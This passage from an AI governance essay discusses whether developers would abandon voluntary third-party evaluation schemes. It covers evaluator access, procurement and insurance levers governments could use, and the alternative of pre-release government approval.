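**Developers would leave voluntary schemes.** Developers can certainly weaken these schemes. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee, although he is glad that OpenAI signed them voluntarily. A stricter scheme might have attracted fewer companies. METR's approach is therefore an attractive starting point, because a developer gives up very little by letting evaluators describe what they couldn't see.

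Governments could make it more expensive for developers to leave the scheme without passing a general law on AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits of the AI systems that governments buy, particularly for health and defense, and requiring explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer that left the scheme would then lose public contracts. But a defense ministry that badly wanted the newest model might grant an exception, which would make the threat less convincing.

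A company that left the scheme would also have to consider what might replace it. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that some proposals would have a government body assess and approve AI systems before release. Given that alternative, a developer might prefer a neutral expert who can overrule it on a grader but cannot stop a launch.
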